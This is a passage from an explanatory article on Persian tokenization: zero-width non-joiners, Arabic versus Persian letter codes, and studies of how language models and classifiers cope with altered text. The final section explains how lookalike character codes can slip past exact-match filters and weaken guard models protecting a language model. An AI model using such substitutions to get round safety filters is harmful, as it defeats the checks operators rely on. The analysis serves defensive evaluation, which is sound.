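Two other methods are in wide use. WordPiece, the method behind BERT, also merges pairs, but it favours pairs whose parts are uncommon elsewhere, so the raw frequency of a spelling matters somewhat less. To tokenize a word, it takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning, then does the same with what remains. Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the pieces that contribute least to predicting the training text. Each surviving piece has a probability, and the program chooses the split with the highest product of probabilities:

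P(split) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × … × p(piece *n*)

Each extra piece multiplies the product by a number below one, so a frequent word that has its own piece usually scores higher whole than split into several parts.

None of the three methods splits words by meaning. In an example from *Fanar*, BPE found the frequent but unrelated token من ("from") in the Arabic word الرحمن ("the merciful").

Changing one letter can also change where a tokenizer splits the rest of a word, and how much changes depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Turkish. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 splits *saatteki* ("in the hour") into *sa*, *atte* and *ki*, but splits the misspelling *saatdeki* into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, which are the word for "hour" and two real suffixes. For the same two spellings, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o changes only one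 piece, from *te* to *de*.

A tokenizer's training text affects which Persian spellings it keeps in large pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a single token for the English typo "teh" than one trained on edited text. Informal Persian often omits the non-joiner, so a tokenizer trained mainly on informal text could split the standard می‌خواهم into more pieces than the irregular میخواهم.

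Developers sometimes normalise text before training a tokenizer on it. *Persian-Phi* (2025) describes adapting a small Microsoft model whose tokenizer had the basic Persian characters but few longer Persian pieces. Its developers normalised Persian Wikipedia, trained a BPE vocabulary of 5,000 tokens on it and added new Persian tokens to the existing tokenizer. If normalisation removed a letter variant from the training text, none of the new tokens can contain it. A user who types that variant gets the new tokens only if the same normalisation runs on the input.

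Merging variants before training appears to give a small but consistent benefit. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) compared tokenizers trained on normalised and unnormalised text in 17 languages, not including Persian. Normalisation changed up to 6% of distinct words and slightly reduced the number of tokens per word across languages and vocabulary sizes.

### When the vocabulary has no suitable piece

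Byte-level tokenizers can represent any character because their vocabularies include all 256 byte values, which can encode any text that has no larger token. Tokenizers that start from characters can't include all of Unicode's roughly 150,000 code points, so they include the common ones and either encode the rest as bytes or replace them with an unknown-token symbol.

When a tokenizer replaces a word with the unknown-token symbol, the word's spelling is lost. In another Turkish example from Altıntaş and colleagues, mBERT's tokenizer replaces *ineğin* ("the cow's") with that symbol but splits the misspelling *inekin* into *in* and *ekin*. The model would receive more information about the misspelled word than about the correct one.

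Splitting text into bytes preserves the spelling but can produce tokens that are only part of a character. Nawaz, Fareed and Sadaf (2026) measured this for Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India with its own extended Arabic alphabet, in *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi*. About 28% of the tokens that Llama 3.2's tokenizer produced were not readable characters on their own. For Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is twice as large, the figure was 0.1%. Tokenizers can also merge bytes across character boundaries. Land and Arnett counted 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that combine whole characters with parts of others.

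A tokenizer's vocabulary can lack some bytes. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports tokenizers that lacked 32 of 128 tested byte values, including the left brace, because those bytes did not appear in their training text and nobody had added the full set by hand.

A tokenizer can also silently drop a character. Nawaz and colleagues converted Sindhi text to tokens and back, then counted the missing characters. One tokenizer deleted every U+06C1, a form of *he* that Urdu uses and that some Sindhi writers type instead of U+0647. The deletions affected about a quarter of the sentences in one test set. The usual measures had shown no problem with this tokenizer, because it produced no unknown tokens or byte fragments.

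This test would not detect the loss of a non-joiner, because Nawaz and colleagues removed all zero-width characters from both texts before comparing them. They did this so that routine clean-up would not count as an error. A similar test for Persian should keep these characters.

### Fourteen tokenizers compared

Altıntaş and colleagues selected 14 existing tokenizers to study how the choice of tokenizer affects language models. The table gives their description of each one and the average number of tokens it uses per Persian word. They call the language Farsi, its name in Iran.

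| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary size | Unicode normalisation | Zero-width characters | Tokens per Persian word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | bytes | 259 | none | three bytes | 7.72 |
| TokenMonster | own method | 32,000 | NFD | keeps | 7.74 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 32,064 | none | keeps | 4.77 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | none | keeps | 4.91 |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | none | keeps | 4.43 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | none | normalises or removes | 1.53 |
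| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | none | keeps | 1.94 |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | none | keeps | 1.92 |
| Qwen-3 | BPE | 151,646 | NFC | keeps | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | none | keeps | 1.93 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 250,680 | none | keeps | 2.01 |
| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | NFC | keeps | 1.85 |
| Gemma-2 | Unigram or BPE | 256,128 | none | keeps | 1.83 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | NFKC | normalises or removes | 1.36 |

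Gemma-2 has two methods in the table because its developers' paper describes Unigram, while the version on Hugging Face uses BPE. TokenMonster applies NFD, which splits characters as NFC does but does not recombine them, so the first letter of آب is left as two characters.

Eleven of the 14 tokenizers keep zero-width characters, though not always as separate tokens, because the newer type of pre-tokenizer lets BPE merge a non-joiner with the letters that follow. ByT5 has no learned vocabulary and passes the non-joiner to the model one byte at a time, as E2, 80 and 8C. Only mBERT and XGLM normalise or remove the character.

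The figures in the last column differ by a factor of more than five. ByT5's tokens are bytes, so at two bytes per letter, 7.72 tokens correspond to words of just under four letters. TokenMonster, whose vocabulary was trained only on English, uses almost the same number, so it must be splitting most Persian text into bytes or other very small pieces. For an English word, ByT5 needs 4.40 tokens and TokenMonster needs 1.75. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so less Persian text fits when each word takes more tokens.

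The difference depends on both the size of the vocabulary and the share of it that covers Persian. mBERT has fewer than half as many entries as BLOOM but uses fewer tokens per Persian word (1.53 against 2.01). Altıntaş and Raffel note that Gemma-2 has six entries for variants of the English word "hello" that differ in features such as capitals and a leading space. They propose giving each language its own small vocabulary, with 8,000 entries in their main design, and choosing the one that matches the input's language.

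The two tokenizers with the lowest figures, XGLM and mBERT, are also the two that do not preserve the non-joiner. Removing the character eliminates a token wherever it would have had its own, and lets the tokenizer use larger pieces that cross the old boundary. How much this contributes is unclear, because both tokenizers also learned their vocabularies from many languages. The figures also depend on how the text is divided into words. Altıntaş and colleagues used a separate program for this, and a program that counted می‌خواهم as two words would lower the average.

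### What a tokenizer gives up either way

If the original text can be restored exactly from its tokens, two different texts can never produce the same tokens, because there would be no way to tell which text to restore. کارها ("tasks") has four stored forms that look identical, two of 10 bytes and two of 13, so a tokenizer that preserves text exactly must give each form a different token sequence.

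Removing the non-joiner reduces the four forms to two, but it also erases a distinction in standard Persian spelling. A tokenizer that does this can't distinguish the standard می‌خواهم from the irregular میخواهم, and a model that uses it can't write the standard form. Altıntaş and colleagues make the same point about XGLM, which can't reproduce decorative Unicode characters because its normaliser converts them to plain ones.

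Replacing the non-joiner with a space loses a different distinction, because the adjective خریداری‌شده ("bought") would become identical to the verb خریداری شده. Removing the non-joiner keeps the two distinct but joins the parts of the adjective. The description of mBERT and XGLM covers both removal and replacement, so it is unclear which distinction each model loses.

A model can also keep the non-joiner and treat it specially. *H-Net++* (2025) describes a model that works on bytes without a tokenizer and adds a second learned embedding wherever the non-joiner occurs. This lets the model learn the non-joiner's role separately from the visible letters, whereas ordinary byte models handle it like any other character.

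A model can interpret two spellings of a word the same way even when they produce different tokens. Each token has its own embedding, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words. If the training text contained both spellings in similar contexts, the model may have learned to treat them alike, much as it can learn that "hello" and "Hello" are the same greeting. If one spelling is rare, the model has fewer examples to learn from. In the models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, inserting zero-width characters into Chinese questions changed the tokens but barely changed average accuracy.

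## What tests have found about models reading altered Persian text

The small models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost about a quarter of their accuracy when zero-width characters were added to Persian questions, but adding them to Chinese questions had little effect. Other researchers have removed the non-joiners from Persian text, or replaced Arabic letter codes with Persian ones, and found almost no effect. These results are compatible because the first test added characters, while the others removed or standardized them.

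### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing two published models reveals little about their tokenizers, because the models also differ in size, design and training text. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models, one for each tokenizer in the comparison above. All have the same design and about one billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian. Where two vocabularies shared a piece, both models started with the same embedding for it.

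From here on, a tokenizer's name refers to the small model trained with it, so "GPT-4o" means a one-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o's tokenizer, not OpenAI's product.

Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, but models with longer tokens saw more text. ByT5 trained on 100 gigabytes and XGLM on 477. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text. The retrained models' average loss of accuracy was 0.24, the same as for the original 14.

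The test consists of 40 easy multiple-choice questions about facts such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week. The researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly, since a model can't lose accuracy on a question it already gets wrong. Native speakers translated the questions and then altered them in ways that real users might. The Persian part has 747 examples and 15 kinds of alteration.

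In most cases only the question changes, and the answer options stay the same. The model does not write an answer. A program calculates how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, corrects for the option's length in bytes, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. The researchers then compute the relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy on ordinary text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on ordinary text

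A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25, because it lost a quarter of its original score. A negative value means the model did better on the altered text.

### What the models lost on Persian

The table gives each model's accuracy on the ordinary Persian questions and its relative drop under three alterations. The last column is for questions with added vowel marks, which Persian writers normally leave out.

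| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Zero-width characters | Arabic keyboard | Vowel marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| BLOOM | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| TokenMonster | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| XGLM | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Aya | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
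| Gemma-2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Tekken | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ByT5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Comma | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Zero-width characters caused an average drop of 0.24 in Persian and −0.01 in Chinese. In English, replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones caused an average drop of 0.11. Among the other Persian alterations, writing Persian in Latin letters caused the largest drop, 0.55, followed by regional dialect (0.30), slips onto neighbouring keys (0.26) and colloquial wording (0.15). Stray zero-width characters, which readers may not notice, were therefore about as harmful in Persian as ordinary typing errors.

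On a set of 40 questions, mBERT's drop would mean going from 32 correct answers to 29, and Qwen-3's from 34 to 21. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could explain many of the smaller ones, since a single question shifts the result by about 0.03. The researchers also retrained Llama-3.2 from two other random starting points. Across the three versions, its average drop over the whole benchmark ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, and its drop from marks on letters in languages other than English ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. The difference between BLOOM's 0.17 and XGLM's 0.19 is therefore too small to be meaningful.

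The relative drop can also make a weak model look robust. TokenMonster lost a smaller share of its accuracy to zero-width characters than Tekken, but it started lower. By these figures, Tekken would answer about 60% of the altered questions correctly and TokenMonster about 57%. The researchers also tried a published method for converting a model's token predictions into byte predictions. It lowered Gemma-2's average drop across the benchmark from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 65%, so the converted model probably did worse on altered text too.

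### Why Persian suffers more than Chinese

Altıntaş and colleagues describe the inserted characters only as invisible ones "like zero-width spaces". The choice matters because a non-joiner can visibly break a word and a zero-width space cannot. In either case, the test measures the effect of adding characters in odd places, not the effect of a writer leaving a non-joiner out.

The researchers suggest that Persian is more sensitive because it relies on both spaces between words and rules about which letters join, and a misplaced invisible character can disrupt both. The joining rules can affect a language model only through spelling, but a model that has learned that non-joiners mark boundaries inside words may also treat a stray one as a boundary.

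Tokenization can also explain part of the difference between the languages, but only part. An extra character breaks up the long pieces that many tokenizers have for common Persian words, while Chinese words are only a few characters long, so there is less to break up. But ByT5 has no long pieces, and its Persian drop of 0.32 was still above average. In Chinese, ByT5 did slightly better with the extra characters than without them (a drop of −0.11).

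mBERT's low figure fits its tokenizer, which normalises or removes zero-width characters. XGLM's tokenizer does the same, but its drop was 0.19, more than BLOOM's and TokenMonster's. If a tokenizer simply deleted all such characters, the ordinary and altered questions would produce the same tokens, and the drop would be zero. One possible explanation is that these tokenizers turn some of the characters into spaces, which would split Persian words in two.

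### What the Arabic-keyboard test includes

The drop of 0.43 for Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard may reflect visible misspellings as well as lookalike letters. Altıntaş and colleagues do not list the characters they replaced. An Arabic layout produces the Arabic codes for *kāf* and *ye*, but ordinary Arabic layouts have no obvious keys for *p*, *ch*, *zh* and *g* (پ, چ, ژ and گ), which Arabic lacks, so a typist has to choose something else. The word پایتخت ("capital"), which several of the questions would contain in Persian, might become بايتخت, with an initial *b* that a reader would notice immediately.

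The equivalent Turkish test makes visible changes, such as replacing *ş* with *s*, as happens on an English keyboard. Turkish and Italian typed this way produced average drops of 0.16 and 0.18. The Persian drop is large by comparison, but that result doesn't show how much of the loss came from lookalike codes and how much from wrong letters. A test that changed only *ye* and *kāf* would separate the two effects.

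The table shows that a model can tolerate one alteration but not another. mBERT had the smallest drop from zero-width characters, but only Aya and Llama-3.2 did worse than it on text typed on an Arabic keyboard. A tokenizer that discards invisible characters still passes the wrong letter codes to the model.

### Larger models and longer training

To test the effect of size, Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. Accuracy on the ordinary Persian questions rose from 70% to 80% with size. Across the whole benchmark, the two smaller models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy when the text was altered, and the largest lost 22%. Size helped more with noise such as typing errors, where the loss in languages other than English fell from 26% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. These losses combine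 several languages, and the researchers give none for Persian alone.

The researchers also ran the benchmark on 20 published multilingual models, most of which had trained on far more text than the 14 research models. Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, had trained on two trillion tokens, about 20 times as many. The published models' average drop was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the research models.

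Some of this improvement is only apparent, because a model that already does poorly on ordinary text has little accuracy to lose. The lowest average drop, 0.09, was for a small XGLM model that answered 25% of the ordinary Persian questions correctly, the same as guessing among four options. Meta's own Llama-3.2-1B answered 45% correctly, compared with 75% for the research model with the same tokenizer.

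Qwen3-8B-Base answered 72% of the ordinary Persian questions correctly. Its average drop was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the research model with the Qwen-3 tokenizer. For unfamiliar keyboards and scripts in languages other than English, its drop was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the research model.

The researchers conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size, length of training or data. The Qwen figures don't fit that conclusion well. Between the two Qwen models, which use the same tokenizer, the average drop fell by 0.15. That is more than the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers (0.17 for TokenMonster and 0.27 for Tekken). Size alone made little difference in the controlled test, so longer training on more varied text is a likely cause, although the two Qwen models differ in too many ways to be sure.

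### Name recognition, where almost nothing changed

In *Orthographic Robustness of Persian Named Entity Recognition Models*, Gagnier and Gagnier (2026) tested five models that mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text, a task called named-entity recognition. Three were made for Persian (ParsBERT, ParsBERT v2.0 and BertNER), and two were versions of the multilingual model XLM-R. The researchers used 5,578 samples from a public Persian collection, altered the text in eleven ways, and compared F1 scores, which measure how well the names a model marks match the correct ones.

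The five scores on the original text ranged from 0.365 to 0.463. They are low because the researchers did not train the models further on this collection. The table shows how much each alteration changed the scores.

| Alteration | Change in F1 across the five models | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic *yeh* and *kāf* replaced with Persian ones | 0.000 to +0.001 | no |
| Non-joiners removed | −0.006 to +0.001 | no |
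| Vowel marks removed | 0.000 | no |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | −0.044 to −0.026 | yes |
| Typing errors in 20% of words | −0.082 to −0.053 | yes |
| Names written in Latin letters | −0.108 to −0.047 | yes |
| Letters swapped for easily confused ones | −0.138 to −0.072 | yes |
| Neighbouring words merged | −0.204 to −0.160 | yes |

The "easily confused" letters are pairs such as س and ث, which both stand for *s* in Persian. They are different letters that readers can tell apart, so that row does not cover letter variants. Writing numbers with Latin digits made no significant difference to four of the models and improved ParsBERT's score by 0.019.

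The test detected the effect of typing errors in 10% of words, so it would have detected a sizeable effect from the non-joiner. One combined alteration put typing errors in 15% of words, removed vowel marks and standardised *ye* and *kāf*. For all five models, the resulting loss fell between the losses from typing errors alone in 10% and 20% of words, as would be expected if the other two changes had no effect.

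Merging words lowered scores far more. When the researchers joined 10% of neighbouring words, which affected about 20% of all words, every model lost roughly 45% of its score. Gagnier and Gagnier conclude that the models depend heavily on correct word boundaries. However, they do not explain how they matched the merged words to the original labels. If a name and its neighbour become one word, a model may lose points for reasons that have little to do with understanding the text.

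### Removing irregularities and adding them

Altıntaş and colleagues put unusual characters into ordinary text, while Gagnier and Gagnier removed characters or replaced them with standard ones. That difference could explain most of the gap between their results.

The samples may have contained little to remove. Gagnier and Gagnier do not report how many non-joiners or Arabic letters they contained. Removing vowel marks left all five scores the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the text had few or none. It could also have had few or no instances of Arabic *yeh* and *kāf*. The proportion of non-joiners varies widely between kinds of text, from 3.2% in Twitter posts to 16.8% in poetry in the training collection for *H-Net++*.

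Some of the models may also never have received the non-joiner, because BERT's standard cleaning step can delete it. If so, removing it beforehand would change nothing, and both ParsBERT models did score exactly the same with and without it. BertNER, whose full name includes "zwnj", was the only model whose score fell more than very slightly, and its loss of 0.006 was too small to be significant.

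Removing a non-joiner usually produces a spelling that people use, so a model has probably learned from many examples of it. Gagnier and Gagnier similarly suggest that the training data already had these features. A zero-width character in the middle of a syllable is much rarer, so a model has had little chance to learn that it means nothing.

Standard Persian text in which only *ye* and *kāf* have Arabic codes is very common, but neither study tests it separately. Gagnier and Gagnier replaced Arabic codes with Persian ones, and the Arabic-keyboard test may have changed other letters too.

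### Arabic text with and without vowel marks

Arabic vowel marks, like those of Persian, are optional. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear on about 83% of words in children's books but only 1.3% of words in news. The researchers tested nine language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, more than 18,000 in all, about school subjects, Arab culture and trustworthiness. Each question came in three versions: with its original marks, with none, and with marks on almost every word.

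Removing the original marks barely changed the average score, which went from 62.8% to 62.7%. Fully marking the questions lowered it to 56.2%, so here too the models handled a removal better than an addition. The original questions had few marks, especially those on culture and trustworthiness, but the results were similar for questions that contained at least one. Those averaged 67.4% with the original marks, 67.0% without them and 59.2% when fully marked.

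The losses varied widely between models. The eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 58.4% to 46.0%, while the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%. In a separate sample of Arabic text, adding full diacritical marks raised the number of tokens per word from 2.6 to 5.8 for Llama and from 2.4 to 6.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score barely fell even though its text was split at least as much, so more tokens per word do not by themselves lead to wrong answers, at least in a strong model.

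Part of the loss may come from errors in the marks. Inoue and colleagues added them with a program that gets about 89% of words right, and a wrong mark can turn one Arabic word into another. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of words with and without marks. These became nearly identical in the middle layers, but so do the representations of unrelated words to some extent, as the researchers point out, so the similarity is weak evidence that the models recognised the two forms as the same word.

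### Classifiers that trained on altered examples

Classifiers' accuracy can fall by much more than a few percentage points. For *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. The models were right 87% to 99% of the time on ordinary tweets. The researchers then altered test tweets to make the classifiers fail, tailoring the changes in letters and words to each one.

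Adding vowel marks reduced AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2% and CaMeLBERT's from 95% to 15%. MARBERT, which was trained on a large and varied collection of tweets, still scored 94%. When letters were replaced with similar-looking ones, AraBERT scored 0% and MARBERT 86%. As in the name-recognition study, these were different letters, often distinguished by a single dot, rather than one letter with two codes.

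Guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero shows how well the researchers had tailored the changes. It does not indicate how often the classifiers would fail on tweets that people happened to write with vowel marks. The classifiers had also been trained only on tweets without vowel marks.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers with altered tweets included, a method called adversarial training. Training took 25% to 40% longer, and accuracy on ordinary tweets fell by one or two percentage points. The next table shows accuracy on altered tweets before and after adversarial training.

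| Classifier | Vowel marks, before | Vowel marks, after | Similar letters, before | Similar letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 2% | 23% | 0% | 21% |
| CaMeLBERT | 15% | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| mBERT | 45% | 56% | 48% | 57% |
| XLM-T | 65% | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| MARBERT | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% |

Every classifier improved, but the weakest remained very weak. The training helped much more with paraphrased tweets, where MARBERT rose from 14% to 62% and CaMeLBERT from 22% to 67%. Alajmi and colleagues conclude that changes to individual characters remain an open problem. The results suggest that adding altered examples to a classifier's training may not be enough for Persian either. Code variants might be easier to learn than different letters, though, because each variant always stands for the same letter.

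### Persian models that work on bytes

*H-Net++* compared a byte model, which groups bytes into longer units as it reads, with six other models on a set of Persian language tasks and on text with deliberately added spelling noise. The noise included damaged non-joiners, missing vowel marks, similar-looking Arabic letters and words in the wrong order.

| Model | Input | Score on ordinary tasks | Accuracy on noisy text |
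|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-fa | tokens | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| mT5-small | tokens | 70.5 | 49.8 |
| ParsBERT | tokens | 73.8 | 52.1 |
| MegaByte-fa | bytes | 69.4 | 58.7 |
| ByT5-fa | bytes | 68.9 | 61.2 |
| H-Net-Base | bytes | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| H-Net++ | bytes | 76.6 | 69.4 |

All four byte models did better on noisy text than all three token models, even ByT5-fa, which had the lowest score in the table on ordinary text. ByT5-fa has no special treatment of the non-joiner, so much of H-Net++'s advantage probably comes from working on bytes. Removing H-Net++'s extra embedding for the non-joiner lowered its score on ordinary text by only 0.7 points, but the developers do not report the effect on its noisy-text score.

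Damage to non-joiners alone produced a similar pattern. With 40% of them damaged, H-Net++ was still more than 50% accurate, while the models with tokenizers deteriorated sharply once the damage passed 20%. The paper does not make clear whether the developers deleted, moved or added non-joiners, a detail that seems important given the name-recognition results.

*H-Net++* reports that similar-looking Arabic letters increased its model's errors by 22%, against 38% for the comparison model, and that missing vowel marks increased them by 18%, against 31%. It does not show the experiments behind these figures. The vowel-mark result is odd, because most Persian text has hardly any vowel marks to remove, and removing them did not change the results of the five name-recognition models.

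In the 14-tokenizer study, however, the byte model ByT5 had one of the largest drops from zero-width characters in Persian, 0.32. That model trained on five languages and ByT5-fa only on Persian, and the two studies used different tasks and kinds of noise. Working on bytes may help with some kinds of damage, but it does not reliably protect a model from stray invisible characters.

### Benchmarks that clean the text first

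Many evaluations can't detect these effects because they standardise the text before a model receives it. Arnob and Mahi (2026), in *One Language, Three of Its Voices*, compared five small open models on Iranian Persian, Dari and Tajiki, the Persian of Tajikistan, which is written in Cyrillic. Before testing, they merged the Arabic and Persian forms of *ye* and *kāf* and normalised the non-joiners. This is reasonable in a study of language varieties, where keyboard differences would confound the comparison. But the scores only measure performance on cleaned text, and someone who types directly into one of the models may get worse results.

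The cleaning also limits what the study can show about informal writing. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly judged the sentiment of 78.7% of short, informal restaurant-delivery reviews but only 61.8% of more formal product reviews. Arnob and Mahi suggest that current models are better suited to informal web text. But informal text probably also has the most irregular spacing, and the cleaning had already removed at least some of it.

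Researchers working on Arabic have often stripped vowel marks similarly, but Inoue and colleagues question this because keeping the original marks did no harm. A benchmark could avoid the problem by reporting two scores, one for the text as people typed it and one for the normalised version. Counting the non-joiners and Arabic codes in the original would also make a result of "no change" easier to interpret.

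The studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Most of the Persian results come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and many come from BERT-type models, whose designs are several years old. GPT-4o, the strongest model in these studies, was tested only on Arabic, and models have advanced a great deal since the August 2024 version used. Its small loss on that test suggests that stronger models may handle Persian variants better too, but Arabic vowel marks are a different kind of change. The tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions, name recognition, sentiment and translation. None of the studies tested an input filter or a guard model on Persian. The sentiment classifiers work most like a filter, but they were Arabic.

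## When a filter, a model and a reader see different text

Someone who searches a library catalogue for کتاب ("book") on an Arabic keyboard may get no results, even if hundreds of titles contain the word. The word looks correctly spelled on screen, but its first letter has a different code from the one in the catalogue. An input filter can miss a word for the same reason. The likelihood depends on the kind of filter, and the consequences depend on what happens to the text afterwards.

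### Three kinds of input filter

The simplest filter searches each message for strings on a list. Suppose a forum's spam list contains جایزه (*jāyeze*, "prize"), stored with Persian *ye*. Someone typing the word on an Arabic keyboard produces جايزه, with Arabic *yeh*. The two versions look identical, but the filter misses the second because an exact match fails if even one of the word's five character codes differs.

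A classifier gives each message a score instead. *CREST* (2025) describes one based on XLM-R, the multilingual model also used in the Persian name-recognition tests, with an added final layer that labels text as safe or unsafe. Such a classifier receives tokens, so a letter variant can change its input and shift the score, but the verdict changes only if the score crosses a threshold. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for Arabic and English that lets each operator choose the threshold, so the same small shift could block a message on one website and make no difference on another.

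Some classifiers count short sequences of characters rather than tokens. In *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan*, Baktash, Dawodi and Ahmadi (2026) trained several classifiers to label Dari survey responses, and the best one counted sequences of two to five characters. The word کتاب contains six sequences of two or more letters. Writing it with Arabic *kāf* changes the three that include the first letter, but this kind of classifier could still use the other three.

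Classifiers also differ in how well they tolerate irregular spelling. *LionGuard 2* (2025) tested several on Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, after adding random misspellings and changes in punctuation and capitals. The F1 score of the developers' own classifier fell only from 87.1 to 85.6 out of 100. The other classifiers' scores changed more, and one rose.

A guard model reads the whole text and judges it against written instructions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that receives a safety policy, a list of categories and the conversation, then writes a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial. As with any language model, an unusual spelling can change how the tokenizer splits a word, but the surrounding words can still make the meaning clear. A message that announces a جايزه and asks for a bank card number still looks like spam. But guard models are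 often small. Qwen3Guard has between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so it may be worse at reading irregular Persian than a larger model it protects.

### When a missed word matters

The claim that a variant spelling can defeat a filter combines four premises:

1. The filter compares stored characters.
2. Nothing normalises those characters first.
3. The model still recovers the meaning.
4. No later check intervenes.

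A filter that matches exact strings will miss a listed word written with different character codes, unless something normalises the text first. This follows from how string comparison works. But the miss affects what a language model does only if the model understands the word and nothing else blocks the request or the answer.

Classifiers and guard models don't compare characters directly. If they have learned to treat two spellings alike, the variant changes nothing, so a different character code may or may not cause them to miss the text.

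Unicode's standard normalisation forms keep the Persian and Arabic letters distinct, so developers have to add their own rule to convert them. The scoring program for *TARAZ* (2026), a set of Persian short-answer questions, converts Arabic letters and digits to Persian ones before it compares a model's answer with the correct answer. Without this step, the program could mark a right answer wrong because its characters have different codes. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), a review of Persian language resources, recommends documenting such rules.

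A developer can also normalise only one side of the comparison. If a moderator adds جايزه to the spam list on an Arabic keyboard, and the program converts incoming messages to Persian codes but not the list, that entry will never match any message, even one with the standard spelling.

The evidence on whether a model understands altered text is mixed. Altered Persian text impaired the small models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, and a model that misreads a request is less likely to give a useful answer. But a single Arabic *kāf* in an otherwise ordinary sentence is a much smaller change than those tested, and a strong model will probably understand the word.

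Developers also train models to cope with bad spelling. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred language model, describes 5,131 training examples in which the question contains errors and the answer addresses what the user meant. Three other models checked that each answer had recovered the intended question. Human reviewers checked 100 of the accepted examples and judged 97 correct. The developers also wrote examples in which the model should ask for clarification because the misspelling is ambiguous, but left them out of the final training. In one Arabic prompt, an extra letter may have turned the name of the city of Riyadh into the word for "sport".

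Training of this kind helps people who type irregularly. But if developers leave the filter unchanged, the model will more often correctly interpret words that the filter misses.

Later checks vary between systems. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes two common safeguards: training the model to refuse unsafe requests, and using separate guard models to check its inputs and outputs. The model may therefore still refuse a request that passes the input filter. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes guard models for AI agents, which can run code and use other software. Its main defence is the check on the user's request, with a check on the agent's response as a backup. A version of Qwen3Guard checks each token of an answer as the model writes it, so it can step in before the answer is complete.

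Spelling variants are less likely to affect a check on the model's answer than a check on the user's input, because a model trained mainly on standard Persian will probably write with Persian character codes, whichever codes the user typed. But if both checks rely on the same guard model and it judges Persian poorly, both can make the same mistake. A library search or a forum's spam list usually has no second check to catch what the first one misses.

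### Misses and false alarms without any intent

Baktash and colleagues asked people in Afghanistan to describe a stressful experience in Dari and to select causes and emotions from a checklist. To prepare the data, they used a program to turn the answers into columns of ones and zeros, one column for each label. Six columns accidentally ended up with only zeros, because the text and the program used different codes for *kāf* and *ye*. One of those columns was for the closure of schools, which applied to 442 of the 737 responses.

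The program produced no error message. After the researchers normalised the text and derived all the labels again, school closure was the second most common of the 12 final labels. They advise anyone who matches keywords in Dari to check for columns of only zeros. That check works when every response has the unexpected code. If half of the respondents had used one keyboard and half the other, the program might have counted about 220 cases, which would not have looked wrong.

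The same mismatch causes false alarms when a program accepts only text that is on a list. Suppose a library's website takes reservations only from registered names, and a member called Karim registered as کریم. If he later types his name on an Arabic keyboard, it becomes كريم. The two look identical, but the website rejects his reservation.

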